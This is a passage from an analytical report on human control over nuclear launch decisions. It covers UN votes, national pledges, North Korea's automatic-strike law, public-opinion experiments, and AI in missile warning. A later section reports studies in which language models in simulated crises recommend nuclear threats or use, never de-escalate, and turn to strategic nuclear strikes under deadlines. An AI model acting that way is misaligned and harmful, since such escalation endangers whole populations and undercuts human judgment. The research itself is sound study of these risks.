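The opponents' explanations do not suggest that they wanted to keep the option of letting machines decide. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on October 31 for Britain and the United States as well, the three governments objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their 2022 commitment to human control.

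The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI might help with disarmament, such as by verifying that countries have destroyed weapons, but not that it might help with early warning. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records similar doubts among countries without nuclear weapons. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but thought the text might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident.

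Russia objected for different reasons, arguing that governments should not separate nuclear AI from the wider military balance and that nuclear states should mainly discuss it among themselves. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate also called the resolution "premature" because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Without definitions, any pledge would be open to many interpretations.

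That last point is a good one, and it applies equally to Russia's own statements on human control. It is also convenient, because a government that wants no outside rules can always ask for better definitions first. Mexico had asked for very little. The resolution created no new body, cost nothing, and asked governments to report on their safeguards only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Egypt voted in favor but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text's ambition and that the nuclear states "still elected to turn their back".

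The American vote also fitted a broader change of policy. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. The United Nations recorded only five votes against the 2025 resolution, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The nuclear powers among them seem to have wanted to avoid outside supervision more than to automate a launch. Leaders who guard their power would vote the same way, but so would governments that distrust the UN.

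### Where the nuclear powers stood in 2026

In May 2026 the Trump administration renewed the American pledge. In its report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "In all cases" is stronger than anything in the 2022 review, since it seems to rule out an exception for the loss of the president or of communications. But the report also drops the earlier phrase "all actions critical to", which required people at every critical point, so one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. Both changes may just be accidents of drafting.

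Meanwhile, American nuclear forces were adopting AI for other work. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this remark to warn that people could lose effective control without anyone deciding to remove it. The remark shows that the United States considers its pledge compatible with a good deal of AI, but it doesn't show that AI assesses missile attacks.

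In its 2026 report on the treaty, Russia states that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. In an earlier comment, responding to a General Assembly resolution of December 2024, Russia described human control over AI weapons as an important constraint and the human decision-maker as the one who bears responsibility for using force. Greater accuracy would not remove this reason for human control, because a machine still could not be held responsible. However, in the same comment Russia opposed putting terms like "meaningful human control" and "reliability" into international agreements. Its appeal to responsibility may have been partly tactical, because if people are already responsible for what their weapons do, Russia can argue that no new rules are needed.

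China's white paper of November 2025 gives a similar reason. It says it is essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons stay under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. The second requirement is about obedience, much like Truman's worry about the dashing lieutenant colonel. The sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it is unclear how far the white paper extends the 2024 statement with Biden.

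India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports the principle of human control over nuclear decisions, and it endorsed the Seoul blueprint. Israel and North Korea do not appear on the Arms Control Association's list.

Talks have not kept up with the statements. The five recognized nuclear powers have sponsored a dialogue among experts and young scholars since 2009, but as of early 2025 it did not cover AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it, and it listed no joint American and Chinese statement after the one by Biden and Xi. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research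 Foundation, an Indian research group, says rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the UN resolution can do.

The proposals of 2026 focus on practical measures. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) calls for security agreements that turn the "broad political principle" into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear state carry out independent reviews of where its systems use AI and how that AI could fail. A government could do this without negotiating with anyone. Reviews would probably be easier for the United States and China than a treaty, since neither would have to show the other its command system.

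### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea is the main exception to this consensus. A law its parliament passed in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un, assisted by a command body he appoints, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers the command and control system, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance, according to the state news agency's English translation.

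The law does not specify what "automatically" means. It could mean that a machine would detect the attack, or the loss of contact with Kim, and fire the missiles, or that officers have standing orders to carry out the plan without waiting to hear from anyone. The law refers to a plan decided in advance and does not mention sensors or computers, which slightly favors standing orders. There is also no public evidence that North Korea has built such a machine. But "immediately" leaves an officer little time to think, and outsiders probably would not know about a secret machine.

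If North Korea's law means standing orders, it is not very unusual, because American presidents gave their commanders similar permission for decades. The officers acting on those orders would still be human, so North Korea could have agreed to the Biden-Xi statement without changing its law.

The trigger in North Korea's law is more unusual than the word "automatically". The Soviet Perimeter system required sensors to record nuclear explosions, and American commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack. North Korea's law requires only that an attack endanger the command system, which a few conventional missiles might do. If unreliable sensors made governments cautious, North Korea should have set a stricter condition than the superpowers did, because it has no known early-warning satellites.

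Kim's vulnerability explains the law better. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if the North attacks, and the North uses the law to warn that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. The threat could work whether or not a machine exists, so Kim had good reason to choose the most alarming word available. A declaration meant to frighten or reassure enemies is weak evidence of how the system works.

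North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and Reddy (2026) reported that the official text appeared online in November (*North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Cole (2026) lists Kim's greater authority over the nuclear forces as one of the revision's four main changes in *North Korea drops new constitution*. The revision also codifies North Korea's claim to be a "responsible" nuclear state, as Han (2026) notes in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*. The preamble makes the "monolithic leadership system of the leader" a basic principle of the state, according to the Pyongyang Examiner's (2026) translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*.

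The leader's stronger constitutional role is compatible with either meaning of the 2022 law. A leader who wants this much control would be unlikely to want a machine that could start a nuclear war while the leader was alive but out of contact. But standing orders carry the same danger, and an officer might also use them too early. Giving one person more authority also makes that person's death more disruptive, which increases the need for an arrangement that takes effect afterward.

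### Are the pledges cheap?

A skeptic would say that these promises required almost no sacrifice. As far as the public record shows, no government that made one was about to let a machine launch its missiles. No inspector can check the software in a command bunker. A government that kept people in charge only because the machines were not good enough would sign the same pledge as one that acted on principle, and could abandon it once the machines improved.

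This view could still be right even though the pledges don't mention accuracy. Saying "We will keep people in charge until the computers are good enough" would alarm a rival, even if it was true, and would start an argument about what counts as good enough. A short pledge that gives no reason is easier to agree on, because Washington and Beijing can accept it for different reasons.

A public promise makes a later change of course harder. A president who wanted an automatic system would now have to contradict two administrations and a statute, and explain the change to allies who had made the same promise. Rivals might respond by automating their own forces. Dean's phrase "norm of responsible behaviour" adds to the difficulty, since a country that describes a rule in those terms can expect to be called irresponsible when it breaks it.

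There is some evidence that the pledge matters. The Trump administration reversed the American vote on military AI at the UN and objected to global rules, but it kept the nuclear pledge and added "in all cases". An administration so hostile to such rules could have left the pledge out if it meant nothing to anyone. But repeating a promise takes little effort, and leaving it out would have caused trouble for no benefit. In 2023 the State Department removed the same language from its declaration and apparently never had to explain why, which suggests the pledge matters less. However, the department was dropping a request to other countries, not its own policy.

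The political consequences of breaking a pledge also depend on why a government wants to automate launch decisions. A government that automates to deter attack has to announce the system and face the full backlash, while one that only wants a backup in case its leaders die can build it secretly and face none unless someone finds out.

A government may be able to let AI effectively make launch decisions without breaking its promise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on assessments that AI produced, or if AI shortened the time for a decision so much that they had to rely on it. A president who approved whatever the system recommended would still be in the loop, so the government would not have reversed its policy and would not face the consequences of doing so.

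The pledges are therefore better at preventing governments from handing launch decisions to AI openly than from doing so gradually. They would be stronger evidence of principle if they required governments to give up something useful now, such as AI that reaches a conclusion about an attack before an officer has examined the data. The American, British and French wording covers informing the decision, so it might be broad enough to require this, but none of the three governments has publicly interpreted it that way.

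## Whether greater accuracy changes people's minds in experiments

No government has had to choose between a president and a machine that was clearly better at recognizing an attack, but researchers can offer ordinary people a similar choice and see whether greater accuracy changes their answers. The clearest experiments are about surgery and drone strikes, which are very different from nuclear war but also involve decisions about who lives and dies.

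### Good outcomes and good records

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports a series of online experiments with Americans and Canadians. In one, 485 people read about an American drone over Baghdad that had spotted a man in a crowded suburb who looked like a known terrorist. Some read that a Colonel Jones decided to fire a missile, and others that a computer called CompNet decided. The missile either killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders, or missed him and killed four children.

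Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make the decision. The colonel averaged 3.53 and the computer 1.90. Both scored higher when the strike succeeded, but the gap between them did not shrink significantly.

That result may still reflect distrust of the computer's accuracy, even though it looks like evidence of principle. One success is a poor guide to how often a machine succeeds, so a participant could be glad that the missile hit the right man and still expect the computer to hit the wrong one next time. Bigman and Gray came closer to testing accuracy with a story about a child who would probably be paralyzed for life. An operation could repair the child's spine but had a 5% chance of being fatal, and participants chose whether a doctor or a computer should decide whether to go ahead. When both had a 75% success rate with such decisions,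 only 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it.

In another version, 482 people each rated either the doctor or the computer instead of choosing between them. Accuracy made no significant difference to the ratings. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63, and a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, even though everyone had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average.

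So the same advantage persuaded most people when they had to choose, but had no measurable effect when they judged the computer by itself. Bigman and Gray think a direct comparison makes the advantage more obvious. The questions also differed. A person may find it inappropriate for a computer to decide and still choose it because the child is more likely to recover. In politics, officials could have to choose between two warning systems, but voters who heard that a computer now controlled nuclear weapons would mostly be judging the computer by itself.

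### How much better the machine has to be

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested the effect of accuracy in a military scenario with 999 American adults. Participants read about a UN-backed force in Nigeria that suspects insurgents are training in a village. Its commander can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone whose software picks it. The researchers varied the stated risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

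When participants read nothing about the risk, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The other percentages for the drone strike in this table are approximate, calculated from the odds ratios the paper reports for the differences between groups.

| Decision | The machine's record compared with the human's | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery (Bigman and Gray) | Equal, at 75% success | 7% |
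| Surgery | Better, at 95% against 75% | 72% |
| Drone strike (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka) | Not stated | 7% |
| Drone strike | Equal | About 13% |
| Drone strike | Modestly better | About 61% |
| Drone strike | Much better | About 66% |

These results don't fit either explanation in its simplest form. If people cared only about accuracy, about half should have chosen the human over an equally accurate machine, but around nine in ten did. Yet most participants chose the machine once it was more accurate, which people with a firm principle of human control would not do. Many seem to use human control as a tie-breaker, or to want a margin of safety before trusting a researcher's accuracy figure.

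Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two groups at random, so their results also show roughly how common each attitude was. About 7% would accept the computer without any advantage, about 65% would require an advantage of up to 20 percentage points, and about 28% would refuse even with a 20-point advantage. Some of that last group might have accepted an even better computer, and others may not have believed the figures. Therefore, at least for surgery, probably fewer than 28% would insist on a human however good the computer was.

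In the drone experiment, about half the participants changed their minds when the advantage in accuracy was modest, but hardly anyone else did when it was much larger. The difference between the last two rows of the table is not statistically significant. This suggests that about a third of the participants had objections that greater accuracy would not easily overcome.

### Why people prefer a human

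People prefer the piloted drone partly because they expect the autonomous one to make more mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk that each drone would hit the wrong people. Their average estimates were about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so expected mistakes can't be the only reason.

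The surveys offer little evidence that concern about responsibility explains the rest. One group read that the two drones were equally risky and that military officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only that the risks were equal, though a sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely to choose it. People also rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choices, although Russia and China give it as their reason for human control.

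Concern for human dignity mattered somewhat more. Participants who scored higher on it were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside once that drone was safer for civilians. A few stated a plain principle, including one who wrote that killing people "needs to be done by human hands".

Bigman and Gray traced part of the aversion to a belief that machines cannot think and feel as people do. When they gave the surgical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, participants found it no more acceptable. They also varied how able a human officer was said to be to reason and to feel. Participants rated the officer at 3.27 with a high ability to reason and 2.71 with a low one, and the ability to feel made a similar difference. People therefore seem to want a human who can reason and feel, not just any human. The experiment doesn't show whether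 they value compassion for its own sake or because they expect a compassionate officer to make better decisions, and only the first would support the principle explanation.

Some researchers object to telling participants that the machine works better. Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that most Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), she criticized an experiment in which Michael Horowitz asked people to assume such weapons would protect American troops and be more effective. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a simple survey doesn't separate people's views on autonomy from their views on weapons. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what the public thinks now, while Horowitz's is better for predicting what people would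 think if machines improved and they believed the improvement was real.

Recent work suggests that Americans are not unusual in responding to accuracy. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI, but it did not include an experiment, so it cannot isolate the effect of accuracy.

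### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might also automate a launch to make its nuclear threats more believable, which has little to do with accuracy. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Thomas Schelling's answer was a "threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two mountain climbers are tied together and one wants to force the other to do something. A threat to jump isn't very convincing, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

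A more drastic method is to give up the ability to back down. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car leaves the other with little choice but to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automatic launch system could have a similar effect. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

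To test this, they asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Putin makes the final decision in the human version, while in the automated version AI launches a weapon if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated group also read that the system was on.

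The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants. Those who read the automated version thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. Of this group, 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human version. Still, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using missiles or aircraft.

In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the study with about 1,060 people. They removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override it. In October they gave the revised versions to 117 members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human one.

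| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO does not cross it | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

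In the second study, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not significantly more willing to give in to it. The MPs were more willing to give in, even though they put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, or may have thought a new kind of threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study set out to test a different one, that automation makes a strike seem more likely.

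Nine points is also only about ten of the 117 MPs, and the effect looks smaller on the original seven-point scale. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons. When the researchers counted the MPs who supported crossing the line, support was about 13 points lower under the automated threat than under the vague one, and automation accounted for about nine of those points. On the seven-point scale, automation accounted for only about a third of the change. The rest came from making the nuclear threat explicit, which Putin could do without automation.

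### Why a bad machine makes a poor threat

The first study's result on accidents creates a problem for the theory. A threat gives NATO a reason to back down only if backing down makes a nuclear strike less likely. What should matter is therefore the difference between two risks:

extra risk from crossing the line = P(strike, if NATO crosses it) − P(strike, if NATO does not)

Automation raised the first probability by about 12 points and the second by about 13, so the extra risk hardly changed. On this calculation, automation gave participants no more reason to back down, yet on average they were more willing to do so. Perhaps they expected Russia to switch the machine off once NATO gave in, or the machine simply frightened them.

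Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could itself persuade the other side to yield. That works on Schelling's mountain, where the danger ends when the climbers step back from the edge, but much less well if faulty sensors could set off the machine whatever NATO does. A government that wanted to blackmail its enemies could therefore tolerate some errors, but would still want sensors that could tell an attack from a training flight.

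Neither the reliability explanation nor the principle explanation predicts that a government might automate launch decisions to make its threats believable. Such a government might accept mediocre machines, because it would want to remove the sensible person who might decide not to fire. It would see human judgment, the usual argument for keeping people in charge, as an obstacle.

Oleg Belyakov's 1985 proposal used some of the same logic, since it involved telling the adversary that the Soviet Union had switched on automatic retaliation. But that system would have responded to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, distinguish such defensive systems, including the one some Americans have proposed, from automation used to seize territory. In their Estonian scenario, the machine would respond to conventional missiles or aircraft, so it would start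 the nuclear exchange.

A leader might have practical reasons not to try this. Unlike a steering wheel thrown from a car, software in a bunker is hidden, so an opponent cannot tell whether it is running or whether someone can still turn it off. The experiment removed this doubt by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat. In a real crisis, Russia might have to demonstrate the system, and even then NATO could suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a small chance that the machine is on may be enough to make the threat more credible. They also concede that leaders may hate to lose personal control.

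The political drawbacks of automation could be smaller than expected. Compared with the human threat, the automated threat did not make the British public significantly more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear disarmament. Most participants already felt so threatened by Russia that automation could add little to their fear. But leaders usually make vaguer threats than either of these, and both explicit threats increased support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament compared with the vague threat.

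### An adviser who is usually right

The MPs put the risk of an accident at about 28% with an automated system and 26% with Putin, which was not a significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have assumed that a government would test such a system thoroughly before using it. If so, they were more optimistic than David Parnas was about testing missile-defense software, and more optimistic than many specialists. In Onderco and Zutt's survey of 85 experts, a large majority thought emerging technologies such as AI increased the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

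Misplaced trust matters even if a person makes the final decision. Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three ways to decide on the child's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor, and 64 the doctor advised by the computer. Most nuclear pledges also allow a machine to advise the person who decides.

This arrangement works only if the person knows when to reject the advice. Suppose the computer is right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, their mistakes are independent, and the only question is whether to operate. They will disagree in 27.5% of cases, and the computer will be right in about 86% of those. The doctor would add nothing by always following the computer and would be right only 75% of the time by always overruling it. To do better than the computer alone, the doctor would have to recognize the roughly one in seven disagreements in which the computer is wrong.

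Automation bias makes this harder, because people used to good advice may stop checking it. It is also hard to tell from reasonable trust, since the computer is right in most disagreements. Schwartz and Horowitz cite earlier research on the problem, including Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study of human and AI-based decisions in national security.

Surveys about who *should* decide can't measure this bias. To measure it, researchers need to give people a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, put them under time pressure, and count how often they follow it. The two kinds of study could produce opposite results. A person may say in a survey that computers shouldn't make life-and-death decisions and then, as an operator, approve everything the computer recommends. People can also distrust a computer and still act on its warnings. The officers on duty on June 3, 1980, distrusted their displays,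 but their checklists still required them to prepare bombers for takeoff.

### From survey answers to launch decisions

Almost everyone in these experiments was an ordinary member of the public, though that may matter less than it seems. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which the public and leaders or other elites almost always responded in the same direction, and to a similar degree about 90% of the time. But studies have found larger differences on nuclear weapons, and the MPs, who are not nuclear commanders themselves, answered differently from the public.

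Participants also faced no consequences for being wrong. Players in war games at least have to act and then face an opponent's response. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a series of these games with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. A similar game could give some teams an automatic launch system and vary its accuracy, which would test the two explanations better than asking people which drone they prefer.

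Schwartz and Horowitz varied whether a machine controlled the launch, but did not vary its accuracy. The surgery and drone experiments varied accuracy, but a mistake in those scenarios could kill one child or the people near one target. Higher stakes alone can justify demanding a better machine, so refusing the machine in the nuclear case would be weaker evidence of a principled objection than refusing it in the surgical case.

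Bigman and Gray could also tell participants that the computer succeeded 95% of the time, because a hospital can count how many patients recover. No country has a comparable record for nuclear attacks, so a president would have to decide how much to trust the engineers' estimate.

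## What AI could make more reliable, and what each explanation then predicts

AI will probably improve some parts of assessing an attack much more than others. Detecting a hot rocket engine from space is fairly simple. Telling whether the rocket is part of an attack is much harder, and developers have far fewer examples to train a machine on.

| Task | Question | Real cases to learn from and test against |
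|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Has a rocket taken off? | Many, from space launches, missile tests and recent wars |
| Classifying it | What kind of object is it? | Many ordinary missiles, but few of an enemy's newest missiles and decoys |
| Combining sensors | Do the satellites, radars and intelligence agree? | Many quiet days, but no nuclear missile attack |
| Estimating the target | Where will it land? | Many test flights on predictable paths, fewer by missiles that maneuver |
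| Judging intent | Is it an attack, a test or an accident? | Many tests, but no nuclear missile attack |
| Recommending a response | What should the president do? | None |

### From detection to intent

Satellites already detect large rockets almost at once, so AI could help most by rejecting signals that don't come from rockets. Agahi describes two ways to do this. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, which might have identified the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. It could also check a sensor's readings for odd patterns that suggest a fault. That check would not have caught the faulty chip of June 1980, because the sensors were working and the chip was in the equipment that sent out NORAD's conclusions.

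There is more room to improve classification. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that classifies an object as a missile or not from its speed, shape and altitude. Agahi thinks the software could reduce false tracks if it works, but apparently no test results are public.

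The Pentagon's recent requests to industry show where its tools are still weak. In February 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for commercial technology, asked for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*). In September, it asked for software to combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports (Peck 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The unit wrote that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". It wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two.

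The unit also wants the software's alerts to work whether an analyst is in the loop, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated. The project is for space and missile threats in general, not for nuclear retaliation. But if one product can support all three arrangements, a military could remove a person by changing a setting, and outsiders might never notice.

Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, wrote in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that combining data from a wider range of sensors could "improve the accuracy and relevance of threat warnings". This is plausible if the sensors' errors are independent. But a fault in the software that merges all the data can distort everything the officers see.

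AI can do less to improve estimates of an ordinary ballistic missile's target. Once the missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, and computers could calculate that path long before modern AI. Hypersonic weapons that maneuver in flight are harder to predict. Software might narrow down their possible targets, but an attacker can keep the real one uncertain by having the weapon turn late. Even a perfect estimate of the target would not show whether the warhead was nuclear.

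Agahi doubts that AI systems understand enough of the political and military background to judge intent. This may be too pessimistic, since a model given every relevant intelligence report could draw on more of that background than a tired duty officer. The more lasting problem is that intent may leave no physical trace, so a missile fired by accident can look exactly like one fired on purpose.

Some planners want to know about an attack even earlier. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, in which the United States would use sabotage, cyberattacks or preemptive strikes to stop missiles before they take off. It reports that the military is increasingly using AI to predict launches. Predicting a launch relies on much weaker evidence than detecting a rocket in flight. Because real attacks are rare, most predicted attacks would be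 false alarms unless the software was extraordinarily accurate. A government that acted on a false alarm could start a war.

Even a huge improvement in one task may therefore improve the whole assessment much less. Suppose that sensor and classification errors cause a serious false alarm once in 10 years, misjudged intent causes one once in 100 years, and false data from an intruder causes one once in 200 years. Together they would cause one about every nine years. If AI made the first kind of error a thousand times rarer and changed nothing else, a serious false alarm would still occur about every 66 years, less than an eightfold improvement.

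It is unclear how much AI the United States already uses for nuclear warning. In 2024 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities and risks. Their *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) concluded that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though it had made some progress in using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattacks.

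Strategic Command sounds more enthusiastic. In October 2024 its commander said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage", according to the Arms Control Association. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Correll told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernized nuclear command and control. Both statements fit Scharre and Depp's account if most of the AI is analyzing data in the background. Neither shows that AI decides whether a missile warning is real.

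### Language models in simulated crises

Because no president has responded to a nuclear missile attack, researchers have studied AI recommendations in invented crises. These studies test a model's judgment rather than its ability to recognize a missile.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and most of these were threats. The model most likely to recommend actual nuclear use did so 1.9% of the time, and it was also the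 most likely to recommend no escalation.

When asked the same question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers partly random, and they shuffled the order of the options. Engineers could therefore probably make a working system more consistent, but that alone would not make its answers more likely to be right.

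The answers also depended on details that an official might choose without much thought. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three recommended them more often when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since countries differ and threats to survival matter, and Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know the right answers. Still, whoever writes the question could influence the recommendation, and a president with ten minutes to decide would be unlikely to ask how an aide had worded it.

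In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. No model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Their threats led to escalation more often than compliance.

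Deadlines changed the results. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three-quarters. Payne writes that one model looked passive when it had plenty of time but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would lose. Every missile attack comes with a deadline, so a model that seems cautious in tests without time pressure might behave very differently with warheads due in ten minutes.

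These are small samples for such large changes, and every game ended with a winner, so the models may have been playing to win rather than acting as they would when advising a real government. Neither study shows that a president would do better. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies with newer ones, which may have better judgment. But a government would have to repeat its tests whenever it updated the model.

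### Consistency, deception and intrusion

Better models make fewer mistakes, but even a model with a high score can be unreliable. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly on a single try and its mistakes were random, it would answer the same question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time.

Specialized warning software might do better than that, but it would have to judge thousands of events a year. At 97% accuracy, it would have misjudged about 114 of the 3,815 events that led to routine conferences in 1980. A military also needs to know how the software performs at its worst, because an unusual event is more likely to cause a crisis than an ordinary one.

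Inconsistency is easier to manage than other errors, because engineers can run the software several times and treat disagreement as a reason for caution. This check misses mistakes that a model makes every time, and adding more models doesn't help if they share a mistake because developers trained them on similar data. If a tenth of each model's false reports came from a gap in the shared training data, requiring three models to agree would make false reports only about ten times rarer. Rival countries that built on similar models could misread each other in the same way during a crisis.

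Deception makes past accuracy an even poorer guide to future performance. Moonlight and geese resemble missiles only by accident, but an enemy can keep adjusting a decoy until it fools the software. The enemy might want to hide a real attack or make a false one look real, and could practice on commercial models that resemble the military one. Engineers can add known tricks to the training data, but a sensible enemy would keep its best ones unused until a war.

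An intruder in the network could change a model's conclusion on its way to the president, much as the faulty chip changed NORAD's messages in 1980. The intruder would not need to fool the sensors, and even a very accurate model would not protect against this.

Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the military had made "tremendous strides" in protecting nuclear command systems over the previous two years but still had to keep ahead of adversaries' attempts to disrupt them. AI could help both intruders and defenders, so officials cannot assume that a network that was secure last year is still secure.

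### Proving that a machine is safe enough

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to set a limit on the risk of an accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year. They take the idea from nuclear power. By 1986 American regulators wanted the average risk of a large release of radioactive material to be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation. Such a limit lets engineers choose how to meet it.

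Nobody could prove, just by watching a launch system run, that it met a limit of one in 10 million on the yearly risk of an accident. By a standard statistical rule, *n* years without an accident give 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so the proof would take about 30 million years. A computer could simulate that many years quickly, but the result would be meaningful only if the simulations resembled a real crisis.

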